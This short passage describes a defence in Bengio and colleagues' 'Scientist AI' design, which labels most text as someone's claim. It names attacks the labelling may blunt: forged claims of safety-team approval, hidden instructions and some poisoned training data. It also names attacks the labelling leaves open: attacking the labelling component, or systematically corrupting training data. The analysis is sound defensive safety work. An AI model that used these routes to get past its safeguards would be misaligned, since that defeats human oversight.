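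Scientist AI labels most text as somebody's claim, which gives some protection against a cruder trick, such as a plan that falsely states that the safety team has approved it. Bengio and colleagues expect the labelling to make hidden instructions and some poisoned training data less effective too. The labelling doesn't rule out an attack on the component that does it, or systematic corruption of the training data.
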